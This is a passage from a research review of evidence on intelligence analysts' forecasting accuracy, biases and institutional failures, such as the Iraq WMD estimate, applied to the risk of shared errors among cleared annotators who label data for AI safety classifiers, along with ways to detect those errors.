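Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts improved on that score by 0.182 because they separated events that happened from those that didn't, but lost 0.016 of the improvement through poor calibration. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A score of 0.240 implies that about 40% or 60% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always gave the same yes-or-no answer would have been wrong at least about 40% of the time.

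The forecasts were somewhat miscalibrated, mainly because of underconfidence, whereas research on expert judgment more often finds overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes improved calibration by changing every 75% forecast to 90% and every 90% forecast to 100%, with matching changes at the low end. This reduced the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones.

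The analysts were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this caution comes from having to defend every assessment to managers and sceptical officials. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry that agencies make the problem worse by training analysts to beware of overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence.

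The record leaves out about a third of the analysts' 2,315 unconditional forecasts. In 372 cases the analysts used words such as "could" without giving a number, and in 381 others the outcome was unclear. Adding back the unclear outcomes raised the Brier score to 0.090, and adding back the vague forecasts raised it to 0.097. Both are still good scores, but the method was lenient towards the unclear cases. It gave unknown outcomes a value of 0.5, so none of those forecasts could score worse than 0.25, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% that proved wrong would score 1.

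Mandel and Barnes had two experts from outside the analysts' division decide what had happened. The experts agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them checked. Some of their disagreements may have been about whether an outcome was clear enough to score, but 10% is still a lot of disagreement about the gold labels when the analysts' own error rate was only 6%.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), the same researchers extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. They translated phrases such as "likely" into numbers and again found that the forecasts were very accurate but underconfident. They found no evidence that the analysts had done well mainly because their topics were easy.

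### Cleared and uncleared forecasters on the same questions

In the United States, cleared and uncleared people have forecast the same events. From 2010 to 2020, intelligence staff could use a prediction market on the government's classified network to buy and sell shares that paid out if a world event happened. The share price served as the group's estimate of the event's probability. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). They traded with points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

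The uncleared forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project won a forecasting competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. A sample of 743 of these volunteers, described in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), was above the public average in intelligence and political knowledge.

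Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the classified market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate as measured by Brier scores, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment. The project scored about 0.15 and the market about 0.23 (lower is better).

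Cleared and uncleared people answered the same unrestricted questions, so this is close to the test with proxy items that nobody has published for annotators. But the two groups also used different methods, so the result is hard to interpret.

Popular accounts overstate the finding. In November 2013 the Washington Post's David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Karvetski (2021), in the Good Judgment paper *Superforecasters*, makes a similar claim about "superforecasters", who routinely ranked in the top 2% for accuracy. But Goldstein's comparison pooled superforecasters with ordinary participants and did not compare individuals. Fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so he cannot have seen the full results.

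In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the research consultancy Arb (2022) reviewed the evidence and attributed part of the gap to how the project combined forecasts. The table gives the relevant comparisons.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment's best algorithm and the analysts' market | The algorithm was 34.7% more accurate |
| Uncleared forecasters' market and the analysts' market | About equally accurate |
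| Plain average of uncleared forecasts and the analysts' market | The analysts' market was notably more accurate |
| Superforecasters' market and Good Judgment's best algorithm, a year later | No statistically significant difference |

The best algorithm took each participant's latest forecast and gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile. It then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, much as Mandel and Barnes did to correct the Canadian forecasts. Goldstein's team picked this algorithm after seeing the results, which can make a method look better than it is. But several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so this choice probably explains little of the gap.

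The difference largely disappeared when both groups used a market. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that market design also affects accuracy. In its randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, a market with an automated pricing rule was more accurate than one where traders had to find each other. The classified market was open only to people with access to the network, and Arb thinks its low trading volume hurt its accuracy.

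Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler use the last row of the table to argue that superforecasters might also have beaten the analysts in a market. The argument is indirect because it links results from two different years and treats a statistically insignificant difference as zero.

Incentives may also have played a part. Analysts chose which questions to answer, and a commenter on Arb's review pointed out that some may have treated the market as a game or a break from their own specialism. Forecasts outside an analyst's specialism, such as a Horn of Africa specialist's bet on the rouble, provide little evidence about the value of expertise.

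The comparison also provides little evidence about the value of secret information in general, because IARPA could give uncleared volunteers only questions it could publish. The two markets' similar accuracy suggests that classified access gave analysts no large advantage on these questions, but secret sources might help more with other subjects, such as the state of a hidden weapons programme.

The most useful result for a restricted labelling pool is in the first three rows, where the same uncleared forecasters looked worse than the analysts, equal to them or much better, depending on how the organisers combined their answers. An agency comparing cleared and uncleared annotators would therefore need to use the same method to combine each group's answers.

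### Analysts reading the same report

Another comparison involving the classified market is closer to labelling, because analysts had to interpret text. Samotin and colleagues note that the market's forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. To compare the two, researchers posted 99 questions from 41 US reports on the market. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied.

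On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to the outcome than the analysts' readings of the reports. But the readings differed widely from one analyst to another. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered, their estimates were 50 points or more apart. All five analysts had clearances and long experience, and their task was only to say what the reports meant.

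The analysts' own opinions may have influenced how they read the reports. They had to give a personal forecast before opening each report, and these forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they later found in the text. Some correlation is natural, since a well-informed reader and a well-informed report should often agree. Arb also highlights a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of the five analysts' own forecasts and the accuracy of their readings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysts answered different sets of questions, and anyone who got easy ones would have scored well on both.

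The market and the reports were both less well calibrated than the Canadian forecasts. Only four of the 15 events for which market prices implied a probability between 60% and 80% happened. Of the 24 events placed in the same range by people's readings of the reports, eight happened. The researchers suspected that their questions were unusually hard. Even so, cleared people in general may not share the Canadian analysts' underconfidence.

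Judging the quality of a report is also difficult for one person. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019) describes a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which raters applied the official US standards for analytic work to intelligence products. Single raters were unreliable, and only groups of three or more produced dependable scores. Mandel and Tetlock complain that agencies pay almost no attention to such random inconsistency because they concentrate on cognitive biases.

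### Framing among federal agents

Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, tested whether intelligence staff are consistent when the wording of a choice changes. They gave 30 problems to 36 people from an unnamed federal agency, 63 students and 54 college-educated adults. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the participant must choose between two programmes:

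| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are |
| Loss | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do |

The two rows describe the same outcomes, and every option saves 200 people on average. Many people still choose the certain option when the problem mentions lives saved, but gamble when it mentions deaths. The agency's staff switched this way more than the students did and were more confident in their choices. The other adults fell in between.

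Reyna's explanation is that experienced people rely more on the gist of a situation and less on the exact figures. In the gain version, the gist is a choice between some people certainly living and perhaps none living, while in the loss version it is between some certainly dying and perhaps none dying. A choice based on the gist therefore tends to change with the wording. When the researchers varied the problems to test this explanation, the students looked as biased as the agents. This suggests that the bias comes from a way of reading the problem that anyone can adopt, rather than from a fixed defect in intelligence staff.

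The agents were volunteers, and the study could not separate the effect of their work from the effects of age or whatever drew them to the job. Most were not analysts. Jarrett (2013), in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*, reports that 77% were special agents, a title US agencies usually give to investigators, and 16% were administrative staff. The group averaged seven years at the agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Spooky Judgments*.

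A framing bias would lead annotators in a labelling pool to make the same error, because they all see the same wording. Suppose one chatbot answer says an evacuation plan would save 200 of 600 people, and another says it would leave 400 to die. Annotators who respond to the gist of each answer may consistently prefer the first, and a reward model would learn to favour its wording.

### Information marked secret

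Cleared annotators often work with documents that carry a classification marking, and the marking can affect their judgment. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments in which people judged information to be better when they believed it was secret. Participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. They also rated government documents more highly when the researchers presented them as secret.

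In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers explain that one experiment used two real policy papers from 1995 about US efforts to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, and the government had since released both. People also tended to think a decision was wiser if it rested on information marked secret, even when the information was the same.

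The abstract describes the participants only as "people" and does not mention clearances, so it is unclear how far the result applies to analysts. Analysts who read classified reports every day have seen many poor ones and may be less impressed by the marking, but their careers depend on access to secrets, which may make them more inclined than most people to believe secrets are valuable. The effect also may not be an error, because if secret documents are better on average, a reader who cannot judge the content has some reason to trust the marking.

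Later work on the public suggests something similar, although it does not repeat the earlier experiments. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two survey experiments on nationally representative samples to test how people react when unnamed officials reveal part of a secret. It argues that these partial disclosures can raise support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

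If cleared annotators do share this habit, they might prefer a model's answer that agrees with a classified assessment over one based on better public evidence. They might also rate a fact as more dangerous because they first read it in a secret document, even though anyone could find it in a library. Uncleared annotators would not make either mistake, since they would not know what the secret documents contain.

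### How far forecasting skill carries over to labels

The Canadian record is good evidence that a small group of cleared specialists can judge difficult factual questions accurately, and that having members with similar careers does not necessarily make a restricted pool biased. But the record depended on conditions that many annotators lack. Analysts often consulted widely with colleagues and other officials, and their managers reviewed every forecast, so each one was closer to a product of the whole office than to one person's label. An annotator who outlines hundreds of aircraft a day cannot get that much help with each one.

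The analysts also decided which forecasts to make. If nobody in the office thought a government might fall, nobody wrote a forecast about it, and the omission did not count as an error. The scores therefore do not measure blind spots like a gap in the nuclear classifier's list of indicators. Annotators who label items that someone else chose avoid part of this problem, though whoever chooses the items may have the same blind spot.

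The scores also don't show whether the errors cluster. The Canadian analysts' forecasts were on the wrong side of 50% about 90 times. Those misses could be scattered across many countries and years, or most could concern one upheaval, such as the Arab uprisings of 2011.

Underconfidence, like uniform strictness, would do little harm to a reward model that only ranks answers, but it could cause errors in a classifier with a fixed cut-off. Suppose annotators rated the danger of prompts as cautiously as the Canadians rated events, so that about nine in ten of the prompts they called 75% likely to be dangerous were dangerous. A classifier that learned their ratings and blocked only prompts rated above 80% would let those prompts through. An agency could correct the ratings only where it knew the correct answers.

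Even when the outcome of a forecast becomes known, agencies rarely use it. Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organisations seldom keep an objective record of their forecasting accuracy, partly because analysts avoid numbers and nobody routinely tracks what happened. The classified market did keep such a record, but one official estimated that finished reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times before its funding ran out in 2020.

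## Analytic culture: fieldwork inside agencies and inquiries into failures

The anthropologist Rob Johnston did research inside the US intelligence agencies on a two-year CIA fellowship that began in September 2001. He looked for reasons why a whole office of analysts comes to share an error, which forecasting records don't explain because they only count errors. He published his findings in *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005). The people he studied wrote reports and did not label data, but cleared annotators may work in similar offices under similar rules, and some are former analysts.

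Johnston interviewed 489 people, of whom 345 had worked in intelligence. The rest were academics, technology researchers and officials who used intelligence reports. He also watched 325 analysts at work and took part in some of their tasks. He found most interviewees through referrals that began with CIA contacts. Because people tend to recommend like-minded friends, he started a second chain of referrals with people he approached without an introduction.

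Johnston began his study four days after the September 11 attacks. Many of his interviewees were angry, which he thought could have made them more candid or less reliable. Security rules prevented him from recording anyone, so readers depend on his notes and his choice of quotations. The study describes habits without measuring how much each contributes to errors. He suspected that intelligence analysts were wrong about as often as people in other complex fields, such as financial analysis.

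### How analysts learn the line

When a policymaker asked a question, analysts usually began by reading "the analytic line", meaning what their organisation had already published on the subject. They then searched new material for an answer, discussed it with colleagues and sent a draft for review. These colleagues and reviewers had often worked on the earlier reports. Johnston concluded that this routine encouraged analysts to look for evidence that fitted the existing view, often without realising it. He added that the existing view was very often accurate.

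Analysts feared that changing the line would lose them their colleagues' trust, and agencies feared that policymakers would take a change of mind as a sign of incompetence. One analyst who had contradicted the line in an early piece told Johnston, "I'm more careful about that now."

A new annotator learns in much the same way. She reads guidelines that other people wrote, studies examples they labelled, and has her work checked against theirs, so she will tend to inherit any gap in the guidelines.

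Most of the analysts said time was one of their greatest constraints. One said the share of their working day spent on long-term studies had fallen from 60% to between 20% and 25% over 15 years. Many also believed that promotion depended on how many short daily items they produced, because managers could count those more easily than judge quality. Starting from the previous report was the fastest way to produce another. An annotator who has to outline hundreds of aircraft a day has a similar reason to reuse last week's answer.

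Secrecy made it harder for analysts to test their existing view of a situation. They used public sources to fill gaps in it, but relied on secret reports to check whether it was right. Johnston argues that secret reports are less varied than public information because they come from a few types of source and pass through the same channels.

Johnston counted at least 160 analytic methods but found no research on which worked best for which problem. Some agencies had no basic training for analysts or had only just introduced it, so people learned from mentors and by trial and error. On its own, this should make errors vary more across agencies, because different mentors teach different habits, though several beginners in one office may copy the same mentor. Agencies have since adopted common standards, but Borek found in *Analytic Tradecraft in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that these standards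 didn't cover everything analysts did or everyone involved.

Adding someone with different knowledge may not help if the group ignores that person. Johnston once joined an 11-member red team, a group that plays the adversary in a war game, for the Defense Department. Seven members had doctorates and the other four had long military experience. Only one had been born and raised in the region concerned. He kept objecting that the adversary would not think that way, or that a plan required too much direct communication. The others largely discounted his advice, and Johnston thought this was because the man lacked academic credentials. The imaginary adversary often behaved like an educated, middle-class American.

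Johnston sympathised with this man, and nobody tested whether his objections were correct. The story still illustrates a difficulty for restricted pools, since, as Johnston notes, someone who could fully represent a foreign adversary probably could not get a clearance. A project may therefore find only one person with the relevant background, and a majority vote would give that person little influence.

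### Mind-sets

The CIA had been warning its analysts about fixed expectations for decades. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for them between 1978 and 1986. He used "mind-set" to mean the expectations through which a person interprets new information, and argued that nobody can do without them.

In the chapter *Perception*, Heuer describes mind-sets as "quick to form but resistant to change". He illustrates this with a series of drawings in which a man gradually turns into a woman. People who see a middle drawing alone are equally likely to see a man or a woman, but the earlier drawings bias people who view the series in order, so those who start with the man keep seeing a man for longer.

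The same could happen to annotators who work through a batch of similar images. If they all see the images in the same order, they may all misjudge the same ambiguous image. Shuffling the order for each annotator would make their errors less alike.

Experience can strengthen a mind-set. In *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer suggests that frequently used connections in memory become ruts. He also warns that an experienced specialist may be among the last to notice when events take a new turn. This is a reason to be cautious about letting the longest-serving annotator settle every dispute, particularly when an adversary has changed its equipment or tactics.

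But mind-sets also save time and are usually right. The CIA's *Combating Mindset* points out that the agency pays analysts to have a view of what is likely before they read the day's reports. It argues that they can usually rely on a view that rests on years of work.

### Recruitment at the CIA

In *Constructing Cassandra*, Jones and Silberzahn (2013) blame the CIA's culture for its failure to anticipate the Cuban missile crisis, the Iranian revolution, the Soviet collapse and the September 11 attacks. They argue, in part, that the agency hired people so alike that it considered too few possibilities. The book grew out of Jones's (2009) doctoral thesis of the same title, which also criticises the agency's preference for secrets, its drive for consensus and its excessive faith in scientific-sounding methods.

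The evidence of uniformity is strongest for the early decades. In 1964 the office that wrote the most important estimates had no black, Jewish or female professionals and only a few Catholics. In 1967 fewer than 20 of the CIA's roughly 12,000 non-clerical employees were African American. The agency also kept out émigrés from communist countries because it considered them a security risk and too ideological to be objective.

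Jones argues that this exclusion harmed the CIA's work on the Soviet Union. Émigré analysts warned that the agency was greatly overestimating the Soviet economy. In the late 1970s the agency put Soviet military spending at 11% to 15% of national output, but the true share later turned out to be about twice as high. The two errors are consistent, because overestimating total output makes military spending look like a smaller share of it.

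The CIA had heard these émigrés and ignored them, so hiring a few might not have been enough. Jones's account of the 1990s raises a similar doubt. The CIA's unit on Osama bin Laden had a disproportionate number of young women, and colleagues mocked it as "the Manson family", after the cult. In 1999 its head, Michael Scheuer, bypassed his superiors to warn the agency's director about al-Qaeda, and he lost the post within days.

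Burkett (2017), of the CIA's History Staff, rejects most of the argument. He says none of the people Jones and Silberzahn present as ignored prophets predicted exactly what would happen. He also cites Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA analyst, who said their picture of the workforce could fit only the 1960s. Jones offers some later evidence, such as a 1999 CIA conference where 34 of the 35 speakers were white men, but conference speakers may not resemble the analysts of the time.

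Burkett's best objection is that the book doesn't explain why the same culture produced the CIA's many successes. He has an interest in defending his employer, but the objection is fair. To find out whether uniform recruitment caused the failures, researchers would need to compare the CIA with a more varied agency working on the same problems. Silberzahn and Jones also concede, in *UK Parliamentary Committee echos our findings on diversity*, that differences in race, gender or religion are an imperfect guide to differences in thinking.

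John McCone, one of the supposed prophets, ran the CIA in 1962. He believed the Soviet Union would risk putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, but his own experts disagreed and left his view out of an estimate they issued a month before the missiles were found. Burkett points out that McCone himself thought his judgment was worth little without hard evidence, and that listening to him could at most have revealed the missiles sooner.

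In a crisis over nuclear weapons, that might still have been valuable. Dissent can be a reason to look again even when it is too weak to overturn the majority. In a labelling project, one dissenting label could prompt someone to order another photograph. McCone's case supports listening to dissenters more than it supports recruiting outsiders, because he headed the agency.

### The aluminium tubes

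In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in an estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (National Security Archive, 2004), that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded five months later and found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor a revived nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, a commission appointed by President Bush concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments.

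According to the commission's findings, reproduced by OnTheIssues (2005), the nuclear judgment depended chiefly on what some aluminium tubes were for. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 of them from Hong Kong. The press account *Alluminium tubes* reports that until then the agencies had agreed that Iraq still wanted nuclear weapons but had not restarted its programme.

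CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear laboratories, argued in detail that the tubes were unsuitable for centrifuges. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* describes a long debate, mainly between these two agencies. Most other agencies sided with the CIA. The tubes were in fact for conventional rockets.

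The CIA asked for outside opinions on the tubes. A National Review account of the dispute says the agency assembled experts from Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges, and that they judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. A much harsher summary of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, reproduced by 911plus, says the CIA turned to outside contractors who did not know enough to disagree. When an agency picks its own reviewers and decides what to show them, their opinion may be less independent than it looks.

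The dispute over the tubes is the closest parallel in this case to an annotator being outvoted. A majority vote among agencies gave no extra weight to the agency with the most relevant knowledge. Trusting the specialists would not have settled the dispute either, because people with centrifuge experience were on both sides. The agencies would have needed a test, such as closely comparing the tubes with those in Iraq's known rockets.

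The question put to the agencies also mattered. The Energy Department rejected the CIA's explanation of the tubes but agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. A dataset that recorded only each agency's answer on the programme would have counted Energy among the majority and left out its view of the tubes, the one point on which it was right. The State Department dissented on the broader question as well, and the Senate committee later agreed with it that the evidence did not make a compelling case.

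The written dissents had some effect. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a private research group, revealed in September 2002 that qualified analysts disputed the claims about the tubes, and the administration had to admit the dispute existed. The institute adds that officials tried to discredit the dissenters, and that several analysts inside the government felt pressure to say nothing in public.

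### One source behind many reports

According to Wikipedia's *Iraq Intelligence Commission*, the judgment on biological weapons rested almost exclusively on an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making them. German intelligence handled him, and American officials did not interview him until after the war. The Defense Department's human intelligence service nevertheless circulated almost 100 reports of his claims.

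One hundred reports look like a lot of evidence to a reader who does not know where they came from. Under the formula for the effective number of raters, reports whose errors are perfectly correlated count as only one. In findings reproduced by 911plus, the commission concluded that the service had not tried to validate Curveball's claims and that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble. Cirincione (2005) points to two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability and lost their positions for "causing waves".

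Labels can hide a common source in the same way. If five annotators mark a truck as a mobile laboratory because they have all read Curveball's description, the dataset still contains five separate labels. Project staff could discover the problem only by asking each annotator what the label was based on, then tracing the answers to their origin.

### Judging a decision after the outcome

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the official inquiries into prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, objected that they too readily blamed the wrong answer on bad analysis. Iraq had once had such weapons, had deceived inspectors and still seemed to be hiding something. Jervis thought the agencies' main conclusion was the most plausible reading of the evidence, although they held it with too much confidence. He thought better analysis would probably have made the estimate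 less certain, but would not have reversed it.

The Senate committee looked beyond the outcome and found that the main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it, as Kerr (2004) reports in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*. Jervis's defence is also weaker for the tubes and Curveball than for the estimate as a whole, because the Energy Department's objections and the early doubts about Curveball existed before the agencies finished writing. The agencies could have taken these warnings more seriously without knowing how things would turn out.

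A label can also be wrong because of bad luck rather than a bad decision. A model learns a reasonable mistake just as readily as a careless one, but retraining the annotators would correct only the careless ones. When the evidence is ambiguous, recording that an annotator thinks an object is 70% likely to be a weapon would help more than storing a plain "yes".

Hindsight makes the two hard to tell apart. Heuer devotes a chapter to how it distorts judgments of intelligence reports. Once people know what happened, they notice the warnings that proved correct more readily than the misleading signs that surrounded them.

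Inquiries also select cases that failed, which can make a common habit look like a cause of failure. If nine out of ten failed estimates had followed the previous line, an inquiry that looked only at failures might blame this habit. But if nine out of ten successful estimates had also followed the line, we could not use the habit to predict which estimates fail. Johnston similarly warns that a method that works in 99 cases can get the blame for the hundredth, and he recommends reviewing successes as well.

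Selection also distorts the record of dissent, but in favour of successes. People remember McCone and the Energy Department's specialists because they were right, while few remember the officials who predicted disasters that never came. An agency would need a record of all its dissents, including the mistaken ones, to decide how much weight a minority opinion deserves. A labelling project can build such a record with little extra work by keeping every annotator's original label and checking a random sample of disagreements when better evidence arrives.

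### What could carry over to labels

Some of the pressures in these accounts come from writing a single report for powerful readers and would have little effect on someone labelling photographs. Others could affect almost any restricted pool. The table roughly separates the two groups, based on how intelligence analysis differs from labelling, because nobody has measured these effects in labelling.

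| Pressure on analysts | Equivalent in labelling | Likely to affect labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from earlier reports | Inherited guidelines and example labels | Yes |
| Review by the senior staff who set the line | A senior annotator who settles disagreements | Yes, especially if the ruling replaces the original labels |
| Many reports from one source | Shared reference files and training material | Yes |
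| Blame for missing a threat | Blame for passing a dangerous item | Yes |
| Agreeing on one text across agencies | None, because a dataset can hold conflicting labels | Little |
| Fear of telling policymakers that an earlier report was wrong | Correcting old labels, usually out of public view | Less |
| Policymakers who want a particular conclusion | A customer who influences the guidelines | Mainly on contested topics |

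Senior review is a particular danger because it can remove evidence of disagreement. Before studying intelligence, Johnston worked on errors in operating theatres, where junior staff were generally unwilling to correct a senior surgeon about to make a mistake. An annotator who expects her supervisor to overrule her may likewise stop recording what she sees. The labels would then show high agreement, and nobody could recover the missing objections from the data.

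Findings about political pressure on intelligence analysts are harder to apply to annotators. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the change between earlier assessments of Iraq and the 2002 estimate suggests, but does not prove, undue influence from policymakers. An annotator who outlines aircraft may not know what any customer hopes to find, though one who rates a model's advice on whether to attack a country probably does.

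The unequal cost of errors could affect both kinds of work. Let $p$ be the probability that a prompt is dangerous, $M$ the cost of missing a dangerous prompt and $F$ the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, an annotator should flag prompts that are more than 50% likely to be dangerous. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%.

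Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of being dangerous. Annotators who use the lower threshold will flag all of them, though about 900 will be harmless. The annotators will agree perfectly, and none will have misread the evidence. But a model trained on the labels will learn to classify all 1,000 as dangerous, and a developer who treats the labels as facts will overestimate the number of dangerous prompts about tenfold.

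A low threshold can be sensible for a nuclear safeguard if the designers choose it openly, but it becomes a problem when a pool applies one without saying so. Agencies tend to hear about attacks they missed, whereas a student whose harmless question is blocked may never complain. A year after September 11, many officials probably also thought it worse to miss a threat from Iraq than to raise a false alarm, which would have pushed several agencies towards the same error.

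People in the same office may not even share a threshold. When Johnston asked what counted as a failure, new analysts tended to worry about getting a fact wrong, while senior analysts and managers worried about being surprised. A junior annotator and her supervisor might therefore both think a prompt has a 10% chance of being dangerous, yet only the supervisor might flag it. If only the supervisor's label is kept, the model will learn her fear of surprise as if it were a fact about the prompt.

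## Tests of ways to detect and reduce shared error

A labelling project that keeps every annotator's original label can study disagreements within its pool, but it can't use those labels alone to detect an error that everyone makes. Someone outside the pool has to label the same items to find such errors. Other remedies change how members of the pool reason, how they handle dissent or how the project combines their answers. Only a few trials of these remedies used intelligence analysts, and the rest used employees, students, crowdworkers and sports fans.

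### Paired panels

In a paired-panel study, cleared annotators and outside specialists would separately label the same proxy items, with the same guidelines and amount of training. The organisers would then compare the two groups' majority labels for each item.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) describes a small precedent, in which two panels each labelled the same 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. One panel consisted of three Muslims or first- or second-generation immigrants to the UK, and the other of three researchers with a Western background. With only three people on each panel, one unusually strict person could make it look as if the groups differed.

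Suppose an agency runs the study with 400 proxy items and five people per panel, and the majority labels differ on 40 items. The 95% interval for the true rate of difference is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} = 0.10 \pm 0.029$$

or about 7% to 13%, assuming that the items are independent.

A cleared panel and an outside panel could disagree on 10% of items even if their pools did not differ. In the earlier example of five raters with independent errors, the majority was right on 94.2% of items. Two such panels from the same pool would give different majority labels on $2 \times 0.942 \times 0.058 = 10.9\%$ of items by chance alone. The agency therefore needs two panels from each pool. If the two cleared panels disagree with each other on 3% of items and with the outsiders on 10%, most of the gap comes from a difference between the pools.

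Even then, the study measures how much the pools differ, not which is right. To learn that, the agency needs outcomes, such as a later photograph of the same aircraft, or adjudicators from neither pool. Suppose adjudicators settle all 40 disputed items and find the cleared panel right on 25 and the outsiders right on 15. If the two pools were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. So 400 items are enough to show that two pools differ by several points, but may be too few to show which is better overall. The agency could still check whether the 15 items the cleared panel got wrong have something in common.

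The adjudicators should also check some items on which the panels agree, since both pools may have learned from the same textbooks. If they check 60 of these 360 items and find no errors, up to 5% of the agreed labels could still be wrong, which is 18 items. Rare blind spots are harder to catch. If one affects 1 item in 400, a random set of 400 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The agency could add more of the cases it suspects but not ones it hasn't thought of, so it would help to have the outsiders write some of the items.

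All of this applies to restricted items only if the proxies resemble them, which the agency can partly test without giving outsiders access. Cleared annotators would label the proxies and a matched set of restricted items. If they disagree much more on the restricted items, or mix up different categories there than on the proxies, the proxies are a poor substitute. Passing this test would not prove that the proxies are good, because the restricted items may mislead cleared annotators in ways they don't notice.

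Better proxies also reveal more of what the National Nuclear Security Administration wanted to protect. A set of prompts that covered every indicator on the agency's list would let an attentive outsider reconstruct much of the list.

With two panels of five from each pool and three minutes per label, the labelling would take 400 hours, or 20 hours for each annotator. Finding ten cleared people would be harder. In a pool of 27, like the one in the illustration for BlueHalo's vacancy, they would be more than a third of the staff.

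Disagreement between AI models could help ration that time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used such disagreement to direct experts' effort when they revised the guidelines for labelling what tutors say to students. Six models then applied each version of the guidelines to 4,032 remarks with labels that experts had agreed on. Accuracy rose most when experts wrote out the reasons for their labels, which took fewer words than answering questions about the guidelines. Editing the guidelines directly took the fewest words but improved accuracy little or not at all. An agency could use this method inside a secure network, with no new clearances. But models share errors too, so the experts would never see the items on which all the models agreed and were wrong.

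### Structured techniques

Intelligence agencies already have procedures meant to protect analysts from their own expectations. The best known is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every hypothesis and every piece of evidence in a grid and marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. She drops evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses, then favours the one with the least evidence against it. Supporting evidence doesn't count, so a hypothesis with eight reports strongly for it and one against would rank below a hypothesis that no report supports or contradicts.

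*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, had half a day's training in the technique and had to use it, while the rest worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and how common each fact was in each tribe. The researchers calculated the correct answer with Bayes' theorem, treating the 12 facts as independent. The last column divides each tribe's probability after the evidence by its population share, which shows how far the 12 facts alone raise or lower its chances.

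| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The man is about as likely to be Acanda as Conda on the 12 facts alone. Conda is the clear answer only when the population shares are included, and the technique has no step for using them. Three of the 25 trained analysts took the shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones.

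Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the correct tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would be right one time in four. The trial was small, and its results are compatible with anything from a 24-point loss to a 29-point gain in accuracy, so it can't rule out a useful benefit. It does show that people trained in a technique may not follow it. Only five of the trained analysts relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as they had been taught. Another 19 added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues think was the better strategy. Nine of the trained analysts also reached a conclusion that didn't match their own grid.

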